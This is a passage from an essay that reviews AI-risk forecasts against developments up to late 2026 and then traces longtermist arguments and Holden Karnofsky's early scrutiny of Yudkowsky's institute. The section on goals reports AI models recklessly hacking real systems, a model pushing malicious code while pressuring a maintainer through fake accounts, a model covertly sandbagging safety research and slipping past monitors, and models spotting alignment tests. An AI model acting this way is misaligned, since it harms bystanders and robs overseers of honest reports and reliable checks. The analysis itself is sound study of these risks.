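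The faster progress may also be narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can train models on them automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even on this task, the newest models had improved in a year from clearly below METR's standard to about level with it.

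OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text, show a sharper change. The usual measure is the loss, also called log-perplexity:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

Here *N* is the number of pieces of text and *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower loss. overfeed.news's *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI calculates the loss in this standard way, the typical probability for the correct next piece rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%. OpenAI thought an avalanche of advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027.

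Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Their data cover 13 models and one set of text, taken from OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, noted that the loss had barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The post also reported that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact.

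The explanation may be more ordinary. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argued on LessWrong that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. Two broader indices of ability, from Epoch AI and METR, show no matching break. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested that this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which the loss does not capture.

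### Whether AI is already speeding up AI

Faster progress supports Yudkowsky's theory of recursive self-improvement only if AI is causing it. METR investigated this at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's index of test results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It also reported that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

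The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and AI programmers were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed a year later, perhaps because it adopted the same technique late. If so, each company sped up once, and no feedback loop is needed to explain the speedups.

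Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, divided the loop into three stages. Better AI has to supply more research labour, the labour has to speed up research despite limited computing power, and the research has to produce better AI again. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident about the first stage. He thought the doubling in speed ruled out the strongest claims that limited computing power would hold research back, but that it could still do so later. He moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards.

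All this took years, which is evidence against the takeoffs of hours or weeks that Yudkowsky thought possible, at least at the levels of ability reached so far. It fits Christiano's forecast best. The growth equation gives a constant doubling time when *a* is 1 and a falling one when *a* is above 1, but we cannot measure *a* from the trend alone, because the AI companies were also spending more each year. Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks far too long.

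### Several leaders, close together

In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind. No single project has come close to outpacing the rest of the world.

Hanson expected ideas to leak and rivals to copy them, and the record since 2012 favours him. DeepMind's mastery of Go did not give it a lasting lead. OpenAI moved ahead in language models, and according to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has since caught up. The companies also depend on chips, electricity and paying customers, much as Hanson predicted. Yudkowsky was closer to right about the kind of product they would sell. Hanson had imagined an economy of many specialised AIs, but the leading products are general systems that one company can apply to law, programming and biology.

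The leading companies keep their strongest models and methods to themselves, and Anthropic said it deleted parts of METR's report to withhold information that could help other developers. A short lead also matters more when progress is faster. If time horizons double every seven months, a company six months ahead has models that can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's can. If they double every 3.6 months, the same lead means tasks about 3.2 times as long. In 2008, Carl Shulman made a similar point about emulations. Rivals remain close in time, but time may not be the right measure of a lead if AIs take over the research.

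### What the machines do with their goals

Yudkowsky and Bostrom predicted that an AI could understand what people want and still pursue something else. Language models can easily tell a human smile from a microscopic drawing of one, which settles one part of Yudkowsky's dispute with Bill Hibbard. But being able to make such distinctions does not mean the models will act on them, and some documented cases are troubling.

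Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four occasions when its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

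A worse incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in July 2026. A Claude model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling the model its target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. This is close to Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing the difference and caring about it.

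Unlike the hypothetical paperclip maker, these models had been told to attack something, and they went too far in doing so. Neither report shows that they sought power for later use or had formed a lasting goal of their own. The cases support the claim that goals can go wrong in capable systems, but provide little evidence about whether the resulting goals would lead to a takeover.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some coding tasks when the instructions presented them as safety research. It completed about 10% of the graded items, compared with about 16% when the instructions presented the same kind of work as research on making AI more capable. Its output did not disclose that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model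 practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

Bostrom had warned that an AI might hide its intentions while it was weak. GPT-6 Astra did hide refusals, but this behavior was associated with ethical doubts about the work, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought that refusing openly would arguably have been right in many of these cases. Scruples that resemble human ones are hard to reconcile with the picture of an alien mind, though a model that hides its refusals is no easier to control.

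Ben Garfinkel had argued that developers would notice bad goals and correct them during development. Developers did notice, and newer Claude models attacked less when the British institute reran its scenario. But those models also stated more often in their output that they were being tested, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model can recognise the test. METR's *Notes* summarises a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 ability tests, which found that recent models can increasingly distinguish alignment tests from ability tests, often because the surroundings look fake or the task looks like a trap.

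### Where the three men stand now

Yudkowsky has become more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares argue that companies grow AIs through training instead of designing them, so nobody can choose or even read the goals that result. They think the outcome is much easier to predict than the path or the date, and they call for an international ban on building more powerful systems, enforced by military means if necessary. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Yudkowsky wrote in a post quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. This is a fair objection to relying on smooth curves for warning, but it also applies to anyone who is certain which abilities will come next.

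Hanson has changed his mind least. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), written soon after ChatGPT had alarmed the public, he argued that an AI could suddenly improve itself and kill everyone only through a long series of unlikely events, including its owners failing to notice what it was doing. He still sees AIs as humanity's descendants, and has since worried more that falling birth rates will shrink the economy and halt innovation. His point about owners looks weaker now that OpenAI's monitors have missed a model holding back, but OpenAI later found and published the problem, so it was not as oblivious as the owners in that scenario would have to be.

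Bostrom's recent work pays more attention to the benefits of superintelligence. *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what would give life a purpose if technology solved every practical problem. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without great advances in medicine. Counting only the interests of existing people, he found that even a high chance of catastrophe could be worth accepting. He often favoured moving quickly until a system was ready, then pausing briefly before using it fully. This is similar to his 2003 advice to build superintelligence soon but carefully. His 2026 conclusions depend heavily on leaving out people who might live later.

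Others think all three exaggerate the importance of the machine itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks a computer can check and what it can do on open-ended work. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

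The growth figures support them so far, and so does a finding in METR's list that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard automated test. Their case is strongest for hospitals, courts and factories, which have to change how they work before they can use a new tool, and weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they finish it. Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano also applies here, because slow adoption elsewhere would not slow a laboratory that needed no one else's permission.

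### Scorecard

| Question | What the debaters expected | What had happened by late 2026 | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Hanson: emulated brains. Yudkowsky: a compact seed AI | Large neural networks learned from human writing | Neither on the route; Yudkowsky on simple, general designs; Hanson on the value of accumulated knowledge |
| Speed of progress | Yudkowsky: possibly a jump within days or weeks. Hanson: perhaps centuries to human level. Christiano: fast but continuous | Years of fairly steady progress, then acceleration | Christiano so far |
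| Self-improvement | Yudkowsky: strong feedback once AI does the research. Hanson: diminishing returns | AI probably speeds up research at one leading company; the size of the effect is disputed | Leans towards Yudkowsky; no explosion yet |
| Economic growth | Hanson: output doubling in weeks or months once machines replace most workers. Christiano: a four-year doubling first | Growth of a little over 3% a year | Nobody yet; Kapoor and his co-authors on the delay |
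| Concentration | Yudkowsky: one project far ahead. Hanson: many competitors | Three leading companies, with open-weight models some months behind | Hanson so far |
| Goals | Yudkowsky and Bostrom: capable AIs with the wrong goals. Hanson: laws and trade matter more than values | Reckless and covert conduct in some tests, but no attempt at lasting power in the cases described | Yudkowsky and Bostrom on the difficulty; their predictions of catastrophe remain untested |

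## The moral argument for putting extinction risk first

A donor can believe that AI might wipe out humanity and still give only to charities that hand out malaria nets, which trials have shown to save lives. To prefer work on AI, the donor needs a reason to think that slightly reducing the risk of extinction is worth more than a large, well-tested benefit to people alive now. Bostrom gave such a reason in two papers from 2002 and 2003, before effective altruism existed, though neither paper is mainly about AI.

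### A category of risk

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft harms one person, who can recover from it. Genocide destroys a whole people but leaves the rest of the world alive. Existential risks threaten everyone, permanently. By this standard neither world war was an existential disaster, because humanity recovered. He divided existential disasters into four classes:

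- **Bangs**: a sudden disaster drives intelligent life extinct.
- **Crunches**: people survive but never develop much further.
- **Shrieks**: an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a small part of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers**: an advanced civilisation slowly loses the things that people value.

A badly programmed superintelligence appears in two of these classes. It is a bang if it wipes out humanity while solving a mathematical problem, as in Yudkowsky's example of the Riemann hypothesis, and a shriek if it takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it. Bostrom ranked the bang scenario fourth of eleven, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (in the form of self-replicating robots, which nobody has yet built), nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion.

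People learned to deal with epidemics, car accidents and dangerous animals by suffering from them and then taking precautions. This method fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the first mistake. Bostrom concluded that people must foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them in advance. The evidence that this prevention works will always be indirect, however, because donors can't count the extinctions a research institute has prevented the way they can count the children who survive malaria.

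Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion. He complained that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. He said so few people were working on the problem because everyone benefits from a safer world whether or not they contribute to it, so markets and governments tend to provide too little safety.

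### Ten million years for one percentage point

The second paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), starts with a loss that hardly anyone had considered, the energy of stars that burn with nobody there to use it. Bostrom estimated how many people could be living on that energy if humanity had already settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He made one estimate for minds running on computers and a more cautious one for ordinary human bodies.

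| | Minds on computers | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| People each star could support | 10^25 | 10^10 |
| People alive at one time | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | about 10^29 | more than 10^13 |

The figure of 10^25 comes from dividing the computing power he thought a star could supply, 10^42 operations a second, by the 10^17 he allowed for a human brain. The last row is based on a life lasting a century, or about 3 billion seconds. Even by the cautious estimate, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost with every second of delay.

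This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom argued that for a utilitarian, who wants to maximise total well-being, it is really an argument for safety. Suppose that a settled region of space would support a civilisation for a billion years, and that each year is worth as much as any other. Starting late loses only the years of delay. Extinction loses all billion. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point therefore gains, on average,

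0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" argues that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years in colonizing space if it reduces existential risk by one percentage point, because galaxies last for billions of years. By the same calculation, starting ten years sooner is worth at most a millionth of a percentage point of added risk. Yudkowsky's early plan to build any superintelligence as fast as possible would therefore have been a terrible bargain even if it had raised the risk only slightly.

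The huge numbers in the table cancel out in this division. To prefer safety to speed, one only needs to think that the future could be very long and that caution reduces the risk. The numbers matter when the choice is between reducing extinction risk and helping people who are alive now. Bostrom coined his title for the value lost through delay, but effective altruists came to use it mainly for the value lost through extinction, as the wiki entry *Astronomical waste* shows with several examples.

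### Maxipok

Bostrom drew a rule from this, which he called "maxipok", in 2002 and restated it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Under this rule, people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He called it a rule of thumb, since there are other moral aims. Maxipok differs from choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction always remains, so the worst case is extinction whatever people do, and planning only for that case would lead them to simply enjoy the time they had left.

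The 2013 paper borrows a thought experiment from Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end a human history that might otherwise continue for another billion years.

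Bostrom then put numbers on this argument. If a billion people can live on Earth for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million of them on average. With computer minds in space, the total becomes 10^52. Even giving this figure only a 1% chance of being right, Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10^20 lives. His own figures give 10^30, ten billion times as many. The error doesn't change his conclusion, because the conclusion depends almost entirely on the size of the imagined future rather than on evidence about what anyone can do.

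The rule can also justify drastic acts. In 2002 Bostrom had argued that if a country insisted on developing a technology likely to destroy the biosphere, other countries might have to attack that country first.

### Why AI, and why so few people mattered

Maxipok does not tell a donor which danger to work on. For that, effective altruists used their three tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability. In a common version, the tests multiply together to give the good that one more dollar does:

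(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first term is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. When the terms are multiplied, the percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Bostrom's argument made importance enormous for every existential risk, so the choice between those risks depended on tractability and neglectedness.

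A million-dollar donation doubles the resources of a field that spends a million a year, but adds only 0.1% to those of a field that spends a billion. If the two problems are equally important and tractable, the money does a thousand times as much good in the smaller field. This argument strongly favored AI risk, which hardly anyone was working on. NASA was already tracking asteroids, and Bostrom had written that he had nothing to add to the vast literature on nuclear war, while Yudkowsky's institute was still working out of four apartments in 2011. A donor who thought AI much less likely than war to end the world could still conclude that work on AI risk was the better use of the money.

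This reasoning has several weaknesses. Experts may neglect a problem because they have looked at it and found nothing useful to do. Shane Legg made this kind of criticism in 2008, when he objected that nobody could make an AI safe without a concrete design to work on. The formula also assumes that the first few researchers achieve something, but a new field may need many people, or tools that do not exist yet, before it makes progress. Finally, the field becomes less neglected as money arrives, so the argument is weaker once companies employ whole teams to work on AI risk than it was when only a handful of people did.

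### Beckstead's more careful version

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher close to both the effective altruism movement and Bostrom, gave the argument its first book-length defence. MIRI's *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013) introduces him as a former director of research at Giving What We Can and summer analyst at GiveWell, a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and a new research fellow at Bostrom's institute. In the acknowledgements to his doctoral thesis, he thanked William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, for reading every chapter, and Bostrom, Ord, Shulman and Parfit for their comments.

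In the thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead set out four assumptions about value:

- The value that one period of history adds does not depend on what happens in other periods.
- A period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one.
- It makes no difference when a period occurs.
- An uncertain prospect is worth its expected value, found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

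He defended the first assumption with a story about world leaders who decide to build a system for deflecting asteroids, then learn that a vast and happy civilisation lived long ago in another part of the universe. It would be strange if the leaders now cared less about the asteroids because the universe had already contained so much happiness. For the third assumption, he used an example from Parfit in which someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it. If future harms count for 5% less each year, as some economists propose, an injury in 110 years matters less than a hundredth as much as the same injury in ten years.

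Beckstead then estimated that humanity's descendants have at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if they do, at least a 1% chance of spreading to other stars and lasting 100 trillion years. Together, these estimates imply an expected future of at least 10 billion years. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would therefore add an expected 10,000 years, or a hundred centuries. He judged this at least a hundred times as good as making the present century go twice as well as it otherwise would.

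Nearly all of those years depend on humanity settling space. Without space settlement, a 1% chance of lasting a billion years gives an expected 10 million years. A one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk would then add only ten expected years, which is worth less than doubling the value of the present century.

Beckstead did not accept maxipok. He thought a lasting improvement in values or political institutions might make the whole future slightly better, and might be easier to achieve than preventing a catastrophe. He preferred the term "trajectory changes", which includes preventing extinction. He also admitted that ordinary good works have effects that spread for centuries, and that nobody knew whether such works were more valuable than projects aimed directly at the far future. He was not very confident in his thesis, but believed most thoughtful people gave it too little credence.

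Later writers called this outlook longtermism. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill presented their argument as more rigorous than Bostrom's and Beckstead's and compatible with a much wider range of moral views. They also argued that people ought to act on it, whereas Beckstead had only asked which results would be best. The movement's introduction, *The Long-Term Future*, is more tentative, recommending the cause particularly to people who expect serious threats within a century and can accept not knowing whether they are having any effect.

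### People who may never exist

Bostrom and Beckstead count a life that never begins as a loss. Many people disagree, because they think a couple who decide against having children have not harmed the children they might have had. On "person-affecting" views of ethics, extinction is bad only for the people who die.

Bostrom had considered the person-affecting view in 2003. He estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a disaster on roughly the scale of poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that someone who held this view should treat existential risk as "very important but not completely dominating". If living people had some chance of surviving to benefit from advanced technology, they would also have a reason to want it before they died of old age. He returned to this trade-off between safety and speed in his 2026 paper on the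 timing of superintelligence.

Beckstead replied that a moderate version of the view changes little. If future people count for a tenth as much as existing ones, his hundred centuries count as much as ten. He found the consequences of a strict version, on which future people count for nothing, hard to believe. For example, it gives no reason to prefer a distant future with billions of excellent lives to one with a vast number of lives barely worth living, because nobody in either has been born yet.

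Mogensen's *What does the future ask of us?* describes a position between these, the common intuition that there is no moral reason to create happy people but a strong one not to create miserable people. The far future could matter enormously on that view too, because it might contain so much misery. But this would be a reason to prevent suffering, and would not by itself favour survival.

Beckstead granted that every known theory of population ethics has serious problems, so his replies show that person-affecting views have serious drawbacks, but not that they are false. Bostrom also listed reasons to prevent extinction that do not depend on counting possible people, such as loyalty to projects that earlier generations began. These reasons make extinction very bad, but not billions of times worse than anything else.

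### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness is a good enough reason to believe in God. Critics often compare the case for working on AI risk to Pascal's wager, but Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) is a better comparison. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill an unimaginable number of simulated people. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a larger number, and the number can grow much faster than the probability of his story falls. Anyone who decides by multiplying probability by value would therefore have to pay him once the number is large enough.

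Yudkowsky worried that an AI would reason this way and sacrifice the Earth for some absurdly unlikely prize. He had no satisfactory solution, so he asked his readers for one. Hanson suggested that very few people can ever be able to decide the fate of a huge number of others, so the more lives a stranger claims are at stake, the less likely it is that one's five dollars will decide their fate. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky applied this "leverage penalty" to people alive today, who seem able to decide the fate of all future galaxies. The penalty gave their position a prior probability of about one in 10^68, but he thought the ordinary evidence that we live on Earth at an early date was easily strong enough to overcome it.

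Yudkowsky denied that his own work relied on a Pascal's mugging. He wrote that high stakes do not make a probability low, and he regretted inventing a phrase that people now applied to any charity with high stakes. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he rejected "multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts" when it came to existential risk. His example was Enrico Fermi, who dismissed a nuclear chain reaction as a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put the chance at ten per cent. Fermi's colleague Isidor Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky thought Fermi's real mistake was to make up a low number with no physical reason for it. In a LessWrong comment, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not pursue a long-term project with a chance of success as low as 1 in 2,000.

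He allowed one exception, for contributions to a large effort that has a reasonable chance of saving the world. Each dollar adds only a minute part of that chance, just as one vote rarely decides an election, but he did not consider this a Pascal's wager because the effort as a whole is not a long shot. The post *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* makes a similar point about risks of one in ten or one in a hundred, the range most people working on AI safety have in mind.

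This is a good defence of Yudkowsky's position, but it does not cover reductions in risk as small as Bostrom's billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. It also requires the probability of disaster to be fairly high, which cannot be established from the size of the future. Beckstead saw that his own assumptions led to what he called fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, beats any finite good. He found that avoiding it meant giving up other principles that seemed obvious. He had no solution, and advised people to go on using their inconsistent principles "tastefully".

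### Karnofsky's warning about estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the calculations on different grounds in August 2011, a year before he reviewed Yudkowsky's institute. In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, he argued that people should treat an estimate of how much good a charity does as one piece of evidence, combine it with what they already know about charities in general, and give it less weight the rougher it is.

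Suppose that charities typically do 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation (the usual distance from the average) of 1. A rough calculation gives one charity a score of 100, with a typical error of 100. If both follow the normal bell curve, each should count in proportion to 1 divided by its standard deviation squared:

(1 × 1 + 100 × 0.0001) ÷ (1 + 0.0001) ≈ 1.01

The charity turns out to be about 1% better than average. If the calculation had given 1,000 with an error of 1,000, the answer would be even closer to 1. A very large estimate raises the answer less than a modest one does if its error grows with its size.

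Among charities that work on extinction, Karnofsky objected only to those that relied on the size of the payoff and offered no strong argument that they could make a difference. His method also depends on how he assumes charities' effectiveness is distributed. On a bell curve, almost no charity can be a hundred times better than average, yet some public health campaigns probably have been. If such successes are more common than a bell curve allows, a high estimate deserves more weight. Yudkowsky tested rules of this kind by asking whether following them would doom a planet that really was in danger, and a sceptic who starts out certain enough will fail that test. Still, Karnofsky's demand for specific evidence was reasonable, and Bostrom's papers contain very little about what a donor's money would achieve.

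### Whether surviving this century is enough

The philosopher David Thorstad accepted for the sake of argument that future people matter as much as anyone else. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he pointed out that people who warn of existential risk usually think it is high. If the risk stays high, he argued, humanity will probably not last long anyway, so saving it this century gains little.

If the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, humanity's expected survival is (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries. When *r* is 20%, this is only four centuries, and removing all risk this century raises it to five. The table compares this constant risk with a risk that later falls.

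| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Expected centuries | Gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 1 |
| 1% | 1% | 99 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.01% | 8,000 | 2,000 |

If the risk of extinction is the same every century, eliminating it for one century gains one century of human life on average, however high or low the risk is. That is a great deal, but it isn't astronomical. Bostrom's argument works only if the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries are very safe. Even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century is too high for his larger estimates, because humanity would then last about a million years on average, and he assumed a billion or more.

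Bostrom had given three reasons to expect such a fall. Once people lived on many planets, a disaster on one could not kill everyone, there would be fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and a superintelligence could help to foresee threats. Beckstead also expected space settlement to make extinction much less likely. Defenders add that they need not be sure of this. A 1% chance of the scenario in the table's last row is still worth 20 centuries, and 1% is far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

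These replies set AI apart from the other risks, because a superintelligence that shared human aims might make later centuries safe. But they also make the argument depend on another forecast. A donor has to believe that AI could be extremely dangerous, that money spent today can reduce the danger, and also that a good outcome would keep humanity safe for a very long time.

### The case without the distant future

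The last of those beliefs is unnecessary if the danger is large and near. More than eight billion people are alive, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save over 80 million of them on average. This argument doesn't depend on space settlement, computer minds or any view about people who will never be born. People who hold a strict person-affecting view or agree with Thorstad can accept it.

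If we count only people alive today, the argument for putting extinction risk first needs a high probability of extinction. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a few decades, a programme that halves the risk saves 400 million lives on average. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the same programme saves 400,000, fewer than malaria kills in a year. Whether it would then be a better use of money than malaria nets depends on its cost and on whether it works.

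## How effective altruist organisations examined the case, 2011 to 2017

Holden Karnofsky advised donors for several years not to fund Yudkowsky's institute, then helped make AI safety a priority for the largest funder in effective altruism. He published his interviews, emails and reasons along the way, including reasons he later abandoned, so readers can see how he tested the argument and what changed his mind.

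Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to found GiveWell in 2007. They looked for charities that could show they helped people, and mostly recommended work against disease and poverty. According to Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky's personal account from 2016, he met several people from Yudkowsky's circle in 2007. One was Carl Shulman, who would soon argue with Hanson about emulations. They pointed him to Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste and told him that AI was the danger to work on. When he tried such arguments on his friends, they generally found the arguments crazy but hard to refute.

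GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), an early blog post on the subject, said that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a pity many people laughed at the subject, but that the Singularity Institute did not seem a good use of a donor's money. In the comments, the writer complained that the usual arguments for existential risk charities would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or its staff, which would make them no help to a donor choosing between those charities.

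Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the Singularity Institute's staff in February 2011. One of their projects was a panel of experts who would make sense of the research on popular subjects such as diet. He got the impression that the institute did not need more money.

### The exchange with Jaan Tallinn

In May 2011 Karnofsky called Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype and now supported the institute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the call and shared Karnofsky's doubts. Karnofsky and Tallinn continued the discussion by email until late June and published the exchange.

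In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn put the chance of human-level AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and Karnofsky did not find this unreasonable. But Karnofsky thought that designing safety tools so early was like trying to design Facebook before the internet. Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one so unlike what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off.

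Most of the emails concern an idea that Karnofsky called "Google Maps AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks. Google Maps works out a route and displays it but does not drive the car. Karnofsky imagined a far more capable program that worked the same way. It would take a request, predict the results of many possible actions, score them and report the best one. The user could then ask about the consequences, change the request or ignore the advice.

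Tallinn replied that a few lines of code could turn this adviser into an agent, by repeatedly querying it for the best action and carrying out the answer. The question might be what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Rival owners would also be under pressure to let their systems work without waiting for people. Karnofsky accepted that such a program would be extremely dangerous, but he was more afraid of its owner. A greedy owner would use it to design weapons and would have no interest in research on Friendliness.

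By the end of their exchange, Tallinn thought Karnofsky's view required a 99% chance that the first AGI would be a harmless adviser that nobody used to build anything else. Tallinn put the chance of this below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky said Tallinn's description was close to his position but left out the outcome he considered most likely, which was that narrower AI tools would make the institute's research obsolete before anyone built an AGI.

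Tallinn asked too much of Karnofsky. A donor who doubts a charity only needs to be confident that the money would do more good elsewhere, even if he is not 99% sure that the charity will fail. But Karnofsky relied on an assumption that now looks wrong. He expected programmers to build a general AI by working out how people make predictions and writing that method down, because he thought a machine could not learn general intelligence by trial and error without a perfect simulation of the world. Language models instead learned a great deal from text, and their developers still do not fully understand how.

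### "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute"

In September 2011 GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, a project that could consider any cause, so GiveWell could no longer rule out the Singularity Institute as outside its scope. In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, why GiveWell still would not recommend the institute. He had three objections to the institute's argument and a longer list of complaints about the organisation.

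Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute had built a superintelligence, written a formal argument that the machine's goals were Friendly, and had a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched the machine on. The argument might contain a mistake or define safety wrongly, or the machine might have good goals but false beliefs about the world. He argued that complex plans usually fail unless people can try them, see what goes wrong and adjust.

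His second objection was that the institute had ignored the safer kind of AI he had described to Tallinn, which he now called "tool AI". A tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some result, but the tool then explains the calculation to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software could run as a tool. He saw no reason for a tool to deceive anyone, since it would not want anything, and he thought people could use a powerful one to study how to build a safe agent. He concluded that if the institute had any effect, it would increase the danger by encouraging work on Friendly agents.

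Karnofsky also considered the institute's scenario too specific because it required a sudden jump to general AI. Specialised programs were overtaking people in one field after another and might transform the world first. He argued that programmers did not separate a program's intelligence from its usefulness; they judged Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for example, by whether it helped people. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly AI would prove irrelevant or meaningless. Ben Garfinkel made a similar criticism in 2020.

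Karnofsky was blunter about the organisation. He saw few impressive endorsements and no achievements showing that its staff were unusually good at reasoning. He had enjoyed most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but he compared them to essays on basketball, which can be sensible and pleasant to read without showing that the author can play. Someone had also stolen $118,803 from the institute in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080.

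Karnofsky still considered work on catastrophic risks promising, and suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a fund until better organisations appeared. He also promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies. The people he thanked for comments on his draft included Amodei, Nick Beckstead and Cari Tuna. Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, later supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.

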